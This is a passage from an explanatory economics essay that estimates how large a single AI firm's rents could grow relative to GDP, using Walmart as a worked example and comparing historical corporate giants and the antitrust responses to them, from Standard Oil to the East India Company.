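# How large a single AI firm's rents could grow relative to national output

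## What is being measured, and how to set up the estimate

An AI firm earns its main income by developing and running artificial intelligence models. The best-known examples are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Google makes competing models, but its parent company, Alphabet, still earns most of its money from advertising. An AI firm sells the use of its models. Individuals pay a monthly subscription for an assistant that answers questions, writes code or runs errands online, and companies buy similar subscriptions for each user. Software developers pay by the token, a piece of text somewhat shorter than a word, and build their own products on top. The model stays on computers that the firm owns or rents, and this computing capacity, or compute, is usually the firm's largest cost.

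An AI firm's size relative to a national economy depends heavily on how we measure it. Walmart, for example, is between 0.03% and about 3% of US output by different measures. The low figure is for rent, the part of a firm's income that it could give up without having to shrink. Rent is the quantity to estimate because it comes closest to the money that a firm's owners can spend as they please, including on politics.

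### Rent and the normal return

In economics, rent is income above what it takes to keep an input in its present use. An engineer who earns $1 million a year at an AI firm and whose next-best offer is $300,000 collects $700,000 in rent.

A firm's rent is its profit beyond all costs, including a normal return on capital, which is the return investors require to supply money at that level of risk. Suppose investors have put $100 billion into a firm and could earn 8% on equally risky investments elsewhere. The firm has rent only if it earns more than $8 billion a year, so if it earns $20 billion, its rent is $12 billion. Accountants deduct interest on a firm's debts but not the return its shareholders require, so reported profit normally overstates rent.

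The firm may not keep all the rent its business generates. Scarce engineers can take some of it through higher pay, and a dominant chip maker can take some through higher prices.

### Repaying research, and monopoly rent

Research costs make an AI firm's rents harder to measure than a supermarket's. An AI firm spends heavily to train a model, then sells its use at prices well above the cost of answering one more question. *How Big Are the Big Multinational Companies?* (De Grauwe and Camerman, 2002) equates a corporation's economic power with its ability to charge more than marginal cost (the cost of one more unit) and so make "excess" profits. By that definition, every AI firm has economic power, and so does every drug maker and film studio, including the ones that lose money. Where most of the cost comes before the first sale, prices have to be compared with costs over the product's whole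 life.

Suppose a model costs $10 billion to train and sells for two years. Each year it brings in $9 billion and costs $3 billion to run, which leaves a margin of two-thirds. If investors require 10% a year, the $6 billion left over in the first year is worth $5.45 billion at the start, and the second year's $6 billion is worth $4.96 billion. Together they come to $10.4 billion, so nearly all of the margin repays the training, and the rent over the model's life is about $0.4 billion. If no rival catches up and the model sells for a third year on the same terms, the rent rises by $4.5 billion to $4.9 billion, so most of the rent in this example depends on how long the lead lasts.

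Economists call income that only covers money already sunk a quasi-rent. Monopoly rent is any income beyond that, and it lasts only if something keeps rivals out, such as a licence, exclusive access to chips, or customers who find it hard to switch. The two are hard to tell apart in practice because research can fail. If half of all such models earned nothing, investors would need about $20 billion back from each success to break even, and a success that looked very profitable would be earning only a normal return. Studying only the surviving firms therefore overstates rent.

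A government could tax away a pure monopoly rent and the firm would carry on as before, but if it taxed away the income that repays research spending, investors would stop paying for new models.

### Revenue, value added and GDP

Revenue is everything a firm receives from sales in a year. Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of all final goods and services a country produces in a year. The official US definition covers goods and services "produced by labor and property located in the United States", according to *Gross Domestic Product (GDP)* (2026) from FRED, the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis.

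The word "final" is there to prevent double counting. De Grauwe and Camerman explain it with a steel company that sells wire to a tyre maker, which sells tyres to Ford, which sells cars to the public. If the wire sold for $20, the tyres for $100 and the car for $20,000, the three companies' sales would add up to $20,120, but the country would have produced only a $20,000 car. Statisticians avoid the problem by counting each firm's value added, which is its revenue minus what it buys from other firms. The steel company contributes $20 (ignoring its own suppliers), the tyre maker $80 and Ford $19,900, for a total of $20,000.

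A firm's value added can also be calculated as the income it generates for labour and capital, so De Grauwe and Camerman added up total wages, depreciation and profit before tax. Rent is part of profit, and therefore of value added, which is why it makes sense to express one firm's rent as a share of GDP. Revenue is not part of GDP in the same way.

### Five ratios, worked on Walmart

Walmart's financial year ran from February 2025 to January 2026. US GDP was $31.4 trillion at an annual rate in the last quarter of 2025, about 5% more than a year before, according to *Gross Domestic Product* (2026), a data page from Ball State University's Center for Business and Economic Research. A round $31 trillion is a fair denominator for the whole period.

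| Measure | Walmart | Relative to US GDP | What it is good for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue (US) | $581 billion | 1.9% | Reach: how much spending passes through the firm |
| Value added (US) | about $143 billion | 0.5% | The firm's real share of national output |
| Rent (US) | about $9 billion | 0.03% | Money the firm could spend or lose and still carry on |
| Market value | $913–991 billion | about 3% of one year's GDP | Investors' expectations, and what owners can sell or borrow against |
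| Largest owners' stake | roughly $450–500 billion | about 1.5% of one year's GDP | Private wealth in a few hands |

Walmart's *Annual Report 2026* (2026) reports total revenue of $713.2 billion, of which $132.0 billion came from abroad. Its *Form 10-Q* (2026) reports revenue for the quarter to April 2026 about 7% above a year earlier. That is close to the growth of GDP before adjusting for inflation, so the ratio of revenue to GDP has barely changed since the annual report.

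Value added has to be estimated, because few companies publish what they buy from others in a usable form. For a retailer, gross profit, or sales minus the cost of the goods sold, is a workable stand-in. Walmart's gross profit was $171.0 billion worldwide, $143 billion of it from its American stores and clubs. This probably overstates value added a little, because it includes the electricity, advertising and other services that Walmart buys. Even so, about three-quarters of what customers pay goes to suppliers.

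Profit is smaller still. Walmart's operating income was $29.8 billion and its net income was $22.3 billion, or 0.07% of US GDP. Subtracting tax from operating income at the rate Walmart paid, about 24%, leaves $22.5 billion for shareholders and lenders. According to the balance sheet, they had an average of about $151 billion invested over the year. Assuming they required an 8% return, the normal return was $12 billion, which leaves $10.5 billion of rent, about $9 billion of it from the United States. Worldwide rent would be $13.5 billion if they required 6% and $7.5 billion if they required 10%. In every case it is at most a few hundredths of a percent of US GDP. The balance sheet also omits most of what Walmart has spent over decades on its brand and organisation, so the true rent may be lower.

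Market value is the price of all a firm's shares. *These Fortune 500 companies are bigger than most national economies* (Gioino, 2026) gives Walmart's as $991 billion in a ranking and about $913 billion in the accompanying text. Either figure is more than forty years of current profit. Investors pay that much because a share is a claim on all future profits, and its value is sensitive to expected growth. If investors require a return *r*, a rent of *R* dollars a year that grows at rate *g* forever is worth *R*/(*r* − *g*) today. With *r* at 8%, a rent of $10 billion is worth $125 billion if it never grows and $333 billion if it grows at 5%. An AI firm can therefore have a very high market value in a year when it makes a loss, and that value is evidence of the rent investors expect in the future.

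An owner's fortune is the company's market value multiplied by the owner's stake, which can be estimated roughly from Walmart's report. Outside shareholders held $392 billion of its stock at the end of July 2025. At about $95 a share, the average price Walmart paid to buy back stock that year, the whole company was worth about $760 billion. Directors, executives and holders of 5% or more therefore owned roughly half, and most of that belongs to the heirs of the founder, Sam Walton. The 1.5% in the table is thus a ceiling for a family's fortune, which several people share. A fortune can matter politically in a way that a company's accounts do not capture, since a person can spend it without asking a board.

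### Three common errors

Comparisons between companies and countries often go wrong. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, critics of globalisation often said that 51 of the world's 100 largest economies were corporations. The figure came from a ranking that compared companies' sales with countries' GDP, even though GDP measures value added and sales do not.

De Grauwe and Camerman redid the ranking for the year 2000. Only a few companies published enough to calculate value added directly, so De Grauwe and Camerman did this for five of the ten largest (General Motors, Ford, DaimlerChrysler, Shell and BP). Value added was between 23% and 28% of sales. They then applied 25% to every industrial company on the list and 35% to every service company. The number of corporations in the top 100 fell from 51 to 37, and only two, Walmart and Exxon, made the top 50. The 50 largest corporations together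 produced 4.5% as much value added as the 50 largest countries.

The correction is right in principle, but its estimates are rough. Walmart ranked 44th with value added of $67.7 billion, a figure that assumes the 35% average for service companies. Walmart's gross profit today is about 24% of sales. If that was also true in 2000, its value added was about $46 billion and it would have ranked around 52nd. So even the corrected figure, if anything, overstates the size of the largest corporation on the list.

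The economist John Quiggin, in *Factoid watch* (2003), agreed that value added is the right measure but objected that many multinationals rely on "tied" subcontractors, whose work counts in the parent's sales but not in its value added. He argued that a comparison with GDP should include them for most purposes. The objection is fairly strong for AI. Suppose two firms have identical models and customers, but one owns its data centres and the other leases them from a cloud company. The owner's value added includes the wear on its machines and the profit on running them. The other firm's does not, even if the cloud company built the site for it alone. Value added can therefore change a great deal when a firm leases its data centres instead of owning them. Economic rent changes much less, because the cost of compute is subtracted either way.

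Another error is to compare a stock with a flow. GDP is an amount per year, while market value is an amount at one moment, so dividing market value by GDP gives a number of years' output, not a share of output. A worker whose house costs five times a year's salary has not spent 500% of that year's income. In May 2026, *Nvidia surpasses Germany* (Yanatma 2026) compared the chip maker's market value of $5.7 trillion with Germany's yearly GDP of $5.45 trillion, while noting that the two measure different things. A share of output cannot exceed 100%, but the US stock market was worth 238.4% of GDP in the second quarter of 2026, according to *The Buffett indicator is flashing a massive warning* (Peck 2026), up from a low of 65.5% in early 2009. Since this ratio can more than triple while output grows steadily, a firm's market value over GDP depends as much on investors' mood as on the firm. It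 is better to compare one stock with another, such as Walmart's market value with that of the whole US stock market, which was roughly $78 trillion in mid-2026. Walmart accounts for a little over 1% of it.

The last error is to divide worldwide sales by one country's GDP. Tomasz Tunguz (2025), a venture capital investor, did this in the notes to *Are We Being Railroaded by AI?*, a blog post on AI spending. He put Walmart at 2.2% of US GDP on sales of $648 billion, Amazon at 2.2% and Apple at 1.3%. Walmart's US sales were only $532 billion, or 1.8% of GDP. The distortion is larger for Apple, which makes more than half its sales abroad.

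The correction needs care for an AI firm because its foreign sales can count toward its share of US output, depending on where its machines and staff are. GDP depends on where the work happens, not where the customer lives. A Walmart shop in Mexico adds to Mexico's GDP, but when a customer in Berlin pays for an assistant that runs in a Texas data centre, most of the value added is an American export and belongs in US GDP. Worldwide rent divided by home-country GDP is a fair gauge of the resources a firm could use to influence its own government, since it can spend foreign earnings there as easily as domestic ones, but the ratio isn't a share of that country's output.

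### The formula

The estimate multiplies three factors:

rent/GDP = *A* × *s* × *m*

The AI spending share, *A*, is total spending on AI models and services divided by GDP. The firm's share, *s*, is the part of that spending that goes to one firm. The rent margin, *m*, is the part of the firm's revenue that is rent. The right-hand side is therefore (AI spending/GDP) × (firm's revenue/AI spending) × (rent/firm's revenue). AI spending and the firm's revenue cancel, leaving rent/GDP.

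The first two factors multiply to the firm's revenue over GDP, which on its own would repeat the error of comparing sales with output. Multiplying by *m* corrects this by converting revenue to rent, which is part of value added. Because the market's size cancels, the estimate also doesn't depend on where the AI market ends. An analyst who counts every app with a chatbot in it will get a larger *A* and a smaller *s* than one who counts only sales by model developers, but the same product. Both factors have to use the same market definition, and spending and GDP have to cover the same territory, so American spending goes with American GDP and world spending with world GDP.

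A small example, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, shows how it works. US GDP is now about $33 trillion, which follows from the third-quarter figures in EconoTimes' *Corporate Earnings Rise to 13.37% of U.S. GDP* (2026): corporate earnings of $4.42 trillion, equal to 13.37% of GDP. Let AI spending be 2% of GDP, or $660 billion. Let one firm take 30% of it, which gives revenue of $198 billion. Let 20% of that revenue be rent:

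0.02 × 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.0012

The firm's rent is 0.12% of GDP, or about $40 billion a year. That is four times Walmart's rent as a share of GDP, on revenue about a third the size of Walmart's American revenue. It is also a little under 1% of all US corporate earnings.

Doubling any one factor doubles the result, and doubling all three multiplies it by eight, so errors in the factors compound. If each factor could plausibly be half or twice the figure in the example, the result could be anywhere from 0.015% to 0.96% of GDP, a 64-fold range.

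A firm's share *s* and margin *m* tend to be high together or low together, because customers who can switch to a strong rival can also bargain for lower prices. This makes the extreme results more likely than they would be if the two moved independently. *A* may move in the opposite direction, because high margins mean high prices, which discourage some customers. A firm that kept its prices down could end up with a smaller slice of a much larger market. If AI raised output substantially, GDP would also grow along with AI spending, and the same rent in dollars would be a smaller share of the economy.

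## How large American firms have become, and what government did

In the worked example, an AI firm collects rent of 0.12% of GDP. Standard Oil probably collected about that much in its best year, and the Supreme Court broke it up in 1911. Apple's rent is more than twice as large relative to GDP, and Apple has not been broken up.

Old accounts rarely have enough detail to calculate rent, so the table compares profit, which is an upper limit on rent. Official GDP figures begin in 1929. Before then, economists estimate that GDP was about $15.5 billion in 1893, $22 billion in 1901 and $32 billion in 1909. These estimates could be off by several percent.

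| Firm and year | Revenue / GDP | Profit / GDP | Value / GDP | What government did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania Railroad, 1893 | 0.9% | 0.26% (before interest) | 5.4% (face value) | Regulated its rates |
| Standard Oil, 1909–10 | no figure | 0.26% | 1.8% | Broke it up in 1911 |
| US Steel, 1901–02 | 2.3% | 0.4% | 6.4% (face value) | Sued in 1911, lost in 1920 |
| AT&T, 1981 | 1.8% | 0.2% | 1.5% | Regulated it, then broke it up in 1984 |
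| Microsoft, 1999–2000 | 0.2% | 0.1% | 6.4% | Won a breakup order in 2000, lost it in 2001 |
| Apple, 2025–26 | 1.4% | 0.4% | 15% | Sued in 2024 |
| Alphabet, 2025–26 | 1.3% | 0.4% | 15% | Won monopoly rulings in 2024 and 2025 |
| Nvidia, 2025–26 | 0.7% | 0.4% | 15% | Restricted its exports from 2022 |

Value is the face value of shares and debt for the railroad and US Steel, and the market value of shares for the others. The ratios for the last three firms divide worldwide sales and profits in their 2025 financial years by US GDP, so they are not shares of American output.

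Over 130 years, the annual profits of the firms in the table ranged from 0.1% to 0.45% of GDP. General Motors, which in 1955 became the first company to earn $1 billion in a year, falls in the middle at 0.28%. The firms are hand-picked, with one year for each, and Nvidia's profit for the current year will almost certainly be higher than the table shows. Still, an AI firm with rent of 1% of GDP would have more than twice the largest profit share in the table.

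### The Pennsylvania Railroad

The Pennsylvania Railroad, which linked New York and Philadelphia with Chicago and St Louis, was the largest business corporation in the United States in the late nineteenth century. In 1893 it took in about $135 million, more than a third of what the federal government collected. Running the trains cost about $95 million, which left some $40 million for lenders and shareholders. It employed over 110,000 people, while the US armed forces had fewer than 40,000.

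The Pennsylvania Railroad's political influence was strongest in its home state, where people joked about a legislator who proposed to adjourn if the railroad had no further business for the house. In 1861 the railroad's lobbyists persuaded the legislature to end a tax on its freight that protected the state's canals.

Congress responded with rules on prices. The Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 required reasonable rates and outlawed secret discounts, though the commission that enforced it could not set maximum rates until the Hepburn Act of 1906. The government took over the country's main railroads during the First World War and returned them in 1920. No court split up the Pennsylvania Railroad. Road traffic and regulated rates weakened it, and in 1968 it merged with its rival, the New York Central, to form Penn Central, which went bankrupt in 1970. Global Financial Data's *Four Centuries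 of Global Leadership* lists Penn Central as the most valuable company in the world from 1912 to 1915. Penn Central did not exist then, so the entry may refer to the Pennsylvania.

### Standard Oil

Standard Oil's share of the American petroleum industry rose from about 4% to 90% during the 1870s. Naomi Lamoreaux (2019), in *The Problem of Bigness*, attributes this mainly to a deal with the railroads rather than to better refineries. In 1872 several railroads agreed to give a small group of refiners, including Standard's president, John D. Rockefeller, discounts on their own freight and a payment on every barrel their competitors shipped. Oil producers rebelled and the plan never took effect. But for a few months refiners outside the group seemed likely to be ruined, and Rockefeller used that time to buy out the other refiners in Cleveland. Standard was then large enough to demand discounts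 without the plan. Pennsylvania cancelled the charter of the company behind the plan, according to the ABA Journal's *May 15 1911 Supreme Court orders Standard Oil breakup*, but Rockefeller continued to buy competitors.

The price of refined oil fell from about 25 cents a gallon to less than 10 during the 1870s. Lamoreaux finds that critics worried less about high prices than about the treatment of competitors and the political uses of so much money.

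The most the Standard Oil trust earned in a year was $83 million, according to Time, or 0.26% of 1909 GDP. The journalist Ida Tarbell, in a chapter reprinted by PageTutor, put its dividends at about $45 million a year, nearly half of its official capital. But Standard's policy was to understate its capital, as Time's *The Standard Oil* explains. If investors had actually put in $500 million and required 8%, the normal return was $40 million, which leaves rent of $43 million, or 0.13% of GDP. If they had put in $300 million, the rent would be 0.18% of GDP.

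Standard's recorded political spending was a small part of this. It gave $250,000 to the fund that Marcus Hanna, the Republican boss of Ohio, raised to defeat William Jennings Bryan in the 1896 presidential election. That is about 0.5% of the yearly dividends Tarbell reported. Some of the worst accusations, such as that Standard bought a US Senate seat, remain unproven.

Political connections did not reliably protect the company either. Ohio's attorney general, David Watson, sued to revoke its charter because it had joined a trust, in which shareholders of many companies handed their votes to one board. Hanna wrote to Watson, a fellow Republican, that the suit was "a great mistake" for someone in line for promotion. A later attorney general alleged that Watson had turned down repeated bribes. Watson won in 1892, but the court only made the company leave the trust. Standard dissolved the trust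 and reorganised in New Jersey, which had recently allowed corporations to own shares in other corporations. The move kept its monopoly intact for another nineteen years.

In 1903 Standard Oil's executives sent a telegram lobbying against the creation of the Bureau of Corporations, a federal agency that would investigate big business. President Theodore Roosevelt released the telegram, which helped the bill through Congress. His administration sued the company in 1906, and the U.S. Circuit Court for the Eastern District of Missouri ruled against it on 20 November 1909, according to the court's *Supplemental Decree*. In May 1911 the Supreme Court upheld the breakup, which split the company into 34.

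Under what the court called the rule of reason, a large combination broke the law only if its purpose was to shut others out of the trade. The chief justice went through Standard's methods one by one to show that this was its purpose.

Mark Twain had a more cynical explanation for the suit against Standard Oil. According to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *Barnum Presidents and Benevolent Monopolists*, he called it "a sham and a pretense" that let Roosevelt pose as a trust-buster while handicapping the firm his other corporate donors feared most. The rule of reason explains why Standard lost in court, but not why the government chose to sue it.

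The breakup did not make the owners poorer, and Rockefeller's fortune grew. By 1916 one of the pieces, Standard Oil of New Jersey, was again the most valuable company in the world. In 1951 Socony-Vacuum, formed from two of the 34 pieces, earned nearly twice as much as the trust had in any year. But the economy had grown much faster, so those profits were less than 0.05% of GDP.

### US Steel

The banker J. P. Morgan formed US Steel in 1901 by merging Andrew Carnegie's steel company with its main competitors. Its shares and bonds had a face value of $1.4 billion, or 6.4% of that year's GDP, but this overstates the company's size. The Bureau of Corporations later valued its physical property at about $680 million, or 3% of GDP, and the rest of the face value rested on expected future profits. In 1904, common shares with a face value of $100 sold for less than $10.

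US Steel cultivated presidents with some success. During the financial panic of 1907, its leaders asked President Theodore Roosevelt whether he would object to their buying a struggling competitor, Tennessee Coal and Iron, and he said he would not. Despite that assurance, his successor, William Howard Taft, sued to break up US Steel in October 1911 and cited the purchase. The suit infuriated Roosevelt and contributed to the Republican split of 1912, when he ran against Taft.

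The Supreme Court ruled for US Steel in March 1920, by four votes to three. The majority wrote that "the law does not make mere size an offense". The company had made about two-thirds of American steel in 1901 but only about half by the time of the trial, and competitors testified that it had treated them fairly. It had invited them to dinners to discuss prices, but the majority took this as a sign of weakness, since a true monopolist would not have needed their help. The company might well have lost if Justices James McReynolds and Louis Brandeis had voted, but they took no part because they had already taken positions against it.

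### AT&T, IBM and Microsoft

AT&T, the Bell telephone company, was the most valuable company in the world for most of the years from 1922 to 1967. In 1981 it had revenue of about $58 billion, profit of about $7 billion and around a million employees. It probably collected little rent, because regulators set its prices to allow a fair return on its investment, and that return was probably lower than the roughly 14% yield on ten-year government bonds that year.

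The Defense Department depended on AT&T's network and laboratories, and it lobbied for the company after the Justice Department sued in 1949 to separate AT&T from its equipment maker. A 1956 settlement kept the firm intact but confined it to regulated telephone services and made it license its patents. In 1974 the Justice Department sued again, over AT&T's treatment of competitors in long-distance calls and equipment. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger urged the administration to drop the case, but William Baxter, who ran the antitrust division, refused. In January 1982 AT&T agreed to give up its local telephone companies, which became seven independent firms on 1 January 1984.

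On the day he announced the AT&T settlement, Baxter also dropped the government's thirteen-year-old case against IBM. IBM had been the most valuable company in the world for most of that time. It was worth about 3.4% of GDP in 1970, more than twice AT&T's ratio in 1981. Baxter saw AT&T as a regulated monopoly that used its control of local lines to hold back competitors in other markets. He thought the IBM case had no merit because the computer business had plenty of competition.

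Microsoft was worth more than $600 billion at the end of 1999, about 6.4% of GDP, though its earnings were only about 0.1% of GDP. It supplied the operating system for most personal computers, and the Justice Department sued in May 1998 over how it had defended that position against web browsers. According to Lamoreaux, the complaint listed exclusive contracts with internet providers and threats against computer makers who favoured other browsers. A judge ordered the company split in two in June 2000. An appeals court threw out the order a year later but upheld part of the finding that Microsoft had broken the law. The new administration of George W. Bush then stopped asking for a breakup and settled. Microsoft had paid little attention to Washington until the mid-1990s and built up its lobbying while the case was under way.

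The Microsoft case may have mattered even without a breakup. Google's Chrome browser, released in 2008, had 63% of the world market ten years later. Lamoreaux asks whether Chrome could have done so well if Microsoft had never been taken to court, which we cannot know.

### Apple, Alphabet and Nvidia

Today's largest American firms are worth far more relative to GDP than the largest firms of the past. Standard Oil was worth 3.9% of GDP in 1900, AT&T 3.4% in 1930 and 4.4% in 1960, General Electric 4.6% in 2000, and Apple 4.5% in 2017, based on Global Financial Data's figures for the largest company of each period. In mid-May 2026 Nvidia was worth 17.6% of GDP, based on the market value and IMF forecast that Yanatma gives. The five largest American companies together were worth $20.8 trillion, or 64% of GDP.

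Part of the gap exists because stocks are far more expensive relative to output than they used to be, and part reflects bets on AI, which can change quickly. Nvidia makes most of the chips that AI firms use to train and run their models. It was worth $4.24 trillion at the end of March, according to Gioino, and $5.7 trillion six weeks later. That increase was 4.5% of GDP, about the same share as General Electric's entire value in 2000.

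Nvidia was worth close to $6 trillion in early October, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia on Verge of Becoming First Company With $6 Trillion Market Value* (2026). On 30 October it closed at $4.93 trillion, behind Apple at $5.03 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *Apple overtakes Nvidia to become world’s most valuable company* (2026). Each company's value on that date was about 15% of US GDP.

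In November Nvidia lost more than $400 billion in market value within days, after revelations about the private life of its chief executive, Jensen Huang, according to The New Indian Express' *Nvidia falls more than 6 per cent* (2026). By 20 November it was only the fourth most valuable American company, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia stock crash* (2026). After another steep fall on 4 December, it was probably worth less than $4.5 trillion, or under 14% of GDP.

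Apple made a profit of about $112 billion in its 2025 financial year. By the method used for Walmart, about $98 billion of that was rent, equal to 0.3% of US GDP. Apple's balance sheet shows roughly $170 billion of shareholders' and lenders' money, and the method subtracts an 8% return on it, or $14 billion, from profit. As with Walmart, the true rent is lower because the balance sheet leaves out some spending, in Apple's case mostly on research.

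The tech firms' political spending is small next to their profits, as Standard's was. Google spent less than $50,000 on federal lobbying in 2002 and more than $18 million in 2017, about 0.14% of its parent company's profit that year. In the first nine months of 2018 it spent more on lobbying than any other corporation. Congress banned corporate donations to national campaigns in 1907, but the Supreme Court's 2010 *Citizens United* decision allowed corporations to spend on elections in other ways, including some that the public cannot trace.

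*Hunting the Big Five* (Langlois 2018) observed that calls to restrain these firms came from across the political spectrum, often with the claim that laws from the age of steel and oil no longer worked. The government has since won cases under those laws. The Justice Department sued Google in 2020, and a judge ruled in August 2024 that the company had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. In September 2025 he declined to make Google sell Chrome, partly because AI chatbots had begun to compete with search engines. He barred exclusive contracts and ordered Google to share some data with competitors. Another judge ruled against Google's advertising technology business in April 2025. The Justice Department sued Apple in March 2024 over its control of the iPhone, and a judge let the case proceed in June 2025.

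With Nvidia, the government has mostly used export controls. It restricted sales of advanced chips to China in 2022. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell one of its stronger chips there if the government received 25% of the revenue. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, travelled to China with Trump in May 2026, but senators of both parties still berated him on 3 December over a relationship with a woman whom US officials accuse of ties to Chinese intelligence, according to The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026).

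### A century of concentration

Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann (2024), in *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration*, used tax records to test whether large firms in general have taken over more of the economy, which individual cases can't show. Since 1918 the US tax authority has published tables that group all corporations by size and give the number of firms and their total assets, sales or income in each group. Kwon and colleagues digitised these tables and estimated how much the largest firms held. The published groups don't line up with the top 1%, so the researchers had to interpolate, but three different methods gave nearly identical results.

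| Measure | Period | Share of the top 1% of corporations |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | 1931–2018 | 70% to 97% |
| Sales | 1959–2018 | 60% to 80% |
| Net income | 1918–1974 | 60% to 79% |

The share of assets held by the top 0.1% rose even more, from 47% to 88%. Manufacturing and mining became concentrated mostly before the 1970s, while services and retailing did so mostly afterwards. The rise therefore began long before the internet, and it continued through decades of both strict and lax antitrust enforcement.

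Lamoreaux, relying on earlier studies, saw no clear trend in concentration over the middle of the century. The tax data are better evidence because they cover all corporations and come from one source. They are also consistent with separate records of the 100 largest manufacturers, whose share of manufacturing assets rose from about 20% in 1909 to over 50% in the 1970s.

These results show less about the size of a single firm than they seem to, because the top 0.1% grew from about 460 firms in 1930 to 5,800 in 2010, as the number of corporations rose from 463,000 to 5.8 million. Kwon and colleagues note that studies of only the 20 or so largest firms tend to find weaker trends. Kwon and colleagues also find no long-run trend in profit as a share of sales, and they make no claim about market power. Corporate concentration has risen for a century, but the profits of the very largest firms have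 stayed within the range shown earlier.

Dominance also became easier to keep. Between 1896 and 1904, about 1,800 American firms merged into some 160 combinations, a third of which began with more than 70% of their markets. Most of these combinations could not keep competitors out. Two-thirds of the 100 largest firms in 1903 had gone out of business or shrunk within two decades, whereas more than 90% of the 100 largest in 1919 had kept or increased the real value of their assets half a century later. Lamoreaux credits the survivors' research laboratories, brands and control of raw materials.

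### Did size predict breakup?

Size did not decide which firms the government broke up. Standard Oil and AT&T, which were both split, had the lowest market values relative to GDP of the eight firms in the first table, and their profits were in the lower half. In 1911 the government also broke up American Tobacco and DuPont, which were much smaller. All eight firms in the table faced a major federal lawsuit or special regulation, which suggests that size attracts the government's attention. But they were chosen because they were famous, and famous firms are often the ones that have been to court. Measuring the effect properly would require counting the large firms that the government left alone.

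Firms' conduct explains more of the government's response, especially before 1940. Standard Oil had used secret discounts to force competitors to sell their businesses, while US Steel had stayed on good terms with its competitors. Lamoreaux explained in EconoFact's *Are Past Antitrust Approaches Appropriate Today* (2024) that Theodore Roosevelt and his followers divided companies into "good" and "bad" trusts, and considered the ruthless ones bad.

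Many large firms both innovated and restricted competition. The big meatpackers grew by inventing a way to ship chilled beef across the country, and then fixed prices. An official report largely cleared them in 1905 and a jury acquitted their managers in 1912, yet in 1920 they agreed to sell their stockyards. Regulators can also disagree about the same conduct. In 2013 the US Federal Trade Commission accepted that Google could be helping users by placing its own services high in search results. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google $2.7 billion for a form of the same practice.

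For about three decades, courts hardly considered firms' conduct. In 1945 an appeals court found the aluminium maker Alcoa guilty of monopoly because it made about 90% of the country's raw aluminium and kept adding capacity before others could. The judge was willing to assume that Alcoa had won its position "by fair means". But no court broke up the company. The usual remedy in that period was to make firms share their patents, and by 1975 the government had obtained 136 such orders, a third of which required no payment to the patent owner.

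How easily a firm can be split up also matters, though Lamoreaux says little about it. Standard Oil was a holding company that owned dozens of other companies, and AT&T's local telephone companies already had their own managers and accounts. A court could separate them by distributing shares. Microsoft had grown mainly from within, and the appeals court gave this as a reason to doubt the breakup order. An AI firm with one research staff and one family of models would be more like Microsoft. If it had instead entered chips, data centres or social media by buying companies, there would be obvious places to divide it.

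Politics and the economy affected when government acted. Standard had its 90% share by 1879 but was not broken up until 1911. Inflation and the decline of American manufacturing made the late 1970s a bad time to attack the country's most successful firms, and courts began to ask only whether consumers were worse off. Changes of president also mattered. Taft sued US Steel after Roosevelt had told the company it need not fear a suit, and the Bush administration gave up the breakup of Microsoft that the Clinton administration had won. Baxter's two decisions in 1982 are a good test of how much the person in charge matters, because both firms were giants and the president was the same. His view of competition in each industry decided which firm stayed intact, against the wishes of the Pentagon.

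## Chartered companies, and firms that dominated small economies

None of the eight American giants made a profit above about 0.45% of GDP. Aramco, the Saudi oil company, earned more than 8% of Saudi Arabia's GDP in 2024 because it sells to the whole world from a fairly small economy. In 1833 the English East India Company collected taxes in India equal to about 5% of Britain's GDP, a size it reached because it governed territory.

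### The East India Company as a trader

Queen Elizabeth I chartered the East India Company in 1600 and gave it a monopoly of English trade with Asia. For most of the next 150 years it was a large but otherwise ordinary importer of spices, cloth and tea. The historian Bowen writes in *The Business of Empire* that its shareholders cared about little beyond their dividends, and that its presence in India amounted to small trading posts at Bombay, Calcutta and Madras. By Bowen's figures, Asia supplied about 13% of British imports in the early 1750s.

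At that time the Company paid an 8% dividend on £3.2 million of stock, or £256,000 a year. British GDP was roughly £100 million, so the dividend was about 0.25% of GDP, within the range of the American firms. (Estimates of British GDP this early could be wrong by 10% or more. The ratios below assume £80 million in 1720, £120 million in 1765 and £450 million in the 1820s and early 1830s.)

The monopoly ran for a fixed term, and the Company got extensions by lending to the government. It had lent £3.2 million by 1708. In 1744, during a war, it lent another £1 million at only 3% interest in return for a fourteen-year extension. The government then owed it the equivalent of more than 4% of GDP.

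### From trade to taxation

In 1756 the ruler of Bengal captured Calcutta. Robert Clive, a Company officer, retook it and defeated him at Plassey the next year. In 1765, after the Company had won further victories, the Mughal emperor granted it the *diwani*, the right to collect taxes in Bengal and two neighbouring provinces.

| Period | Income | Amount a year | Relative to British GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
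| Early 1750s | Dividends, paid from trade | £0.26 million | 0.25% |
| After 1765 | Taxes from Bengal, before costs | £2–4 million | 2–3% |
| 1819–29 | Trading profit | £0.7–1.1 million | 0.2–0.25% |
| 1822–23 | Indian taxes left after all costs | £4.9 million | 1.1% |
| 1833 | Indian taxes, before costs | £22.7 million | 5% |

The East India Company's Bengal taxes alone were worth between a fifth and two-fifths of what the British government collected at home. Bowen reports that the Company ruled 93.7 million people by 1833.

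Very little of this money was rent for shareholders. Until the 1820s the army accounted for about three-quarters of the Company's spending in India, and wars of conquest kept raising the cost. The £4.9 million surplus was the largest among the years with comparable figures, which are five years apart. Ten years later the Company was spending more than it collected.

The directors in London had not wanted an empire. The Company's secretary told the House of Commons in 1767 that "it is commercial interest only we look for". But letters took months to reach India, and the men there gained personally from conquest. Clive accepted £234,000 from the new ruler he installed after Plassey, and later an income of about £27,000 a year. By comparison, all the shareholders together received £256,000 a year in the early 1750s. The Company's men in India resembled the scarce engineers who take part of an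 AI firm's rent through higher pay, but they could also start wars. Many of them bought country estates and seats in Parliament, and about 45 "nabobs", as critics called men who came home rich from India, sat in the House of Commons in the late 1780s.

### How Parliament took control

At first politicians mostly wanted a share of the money. The Crown had a claim to territory won by conquest, but the Company argued that the taxes were its private property because the emperor had granted them. In 1767 the two sides put the question off, and the Company agreed to pay the government £400,000 a year. Few members of Parliament knew much about India, and according to Bowen most regarded its problems as the Company's affair until about 1772.

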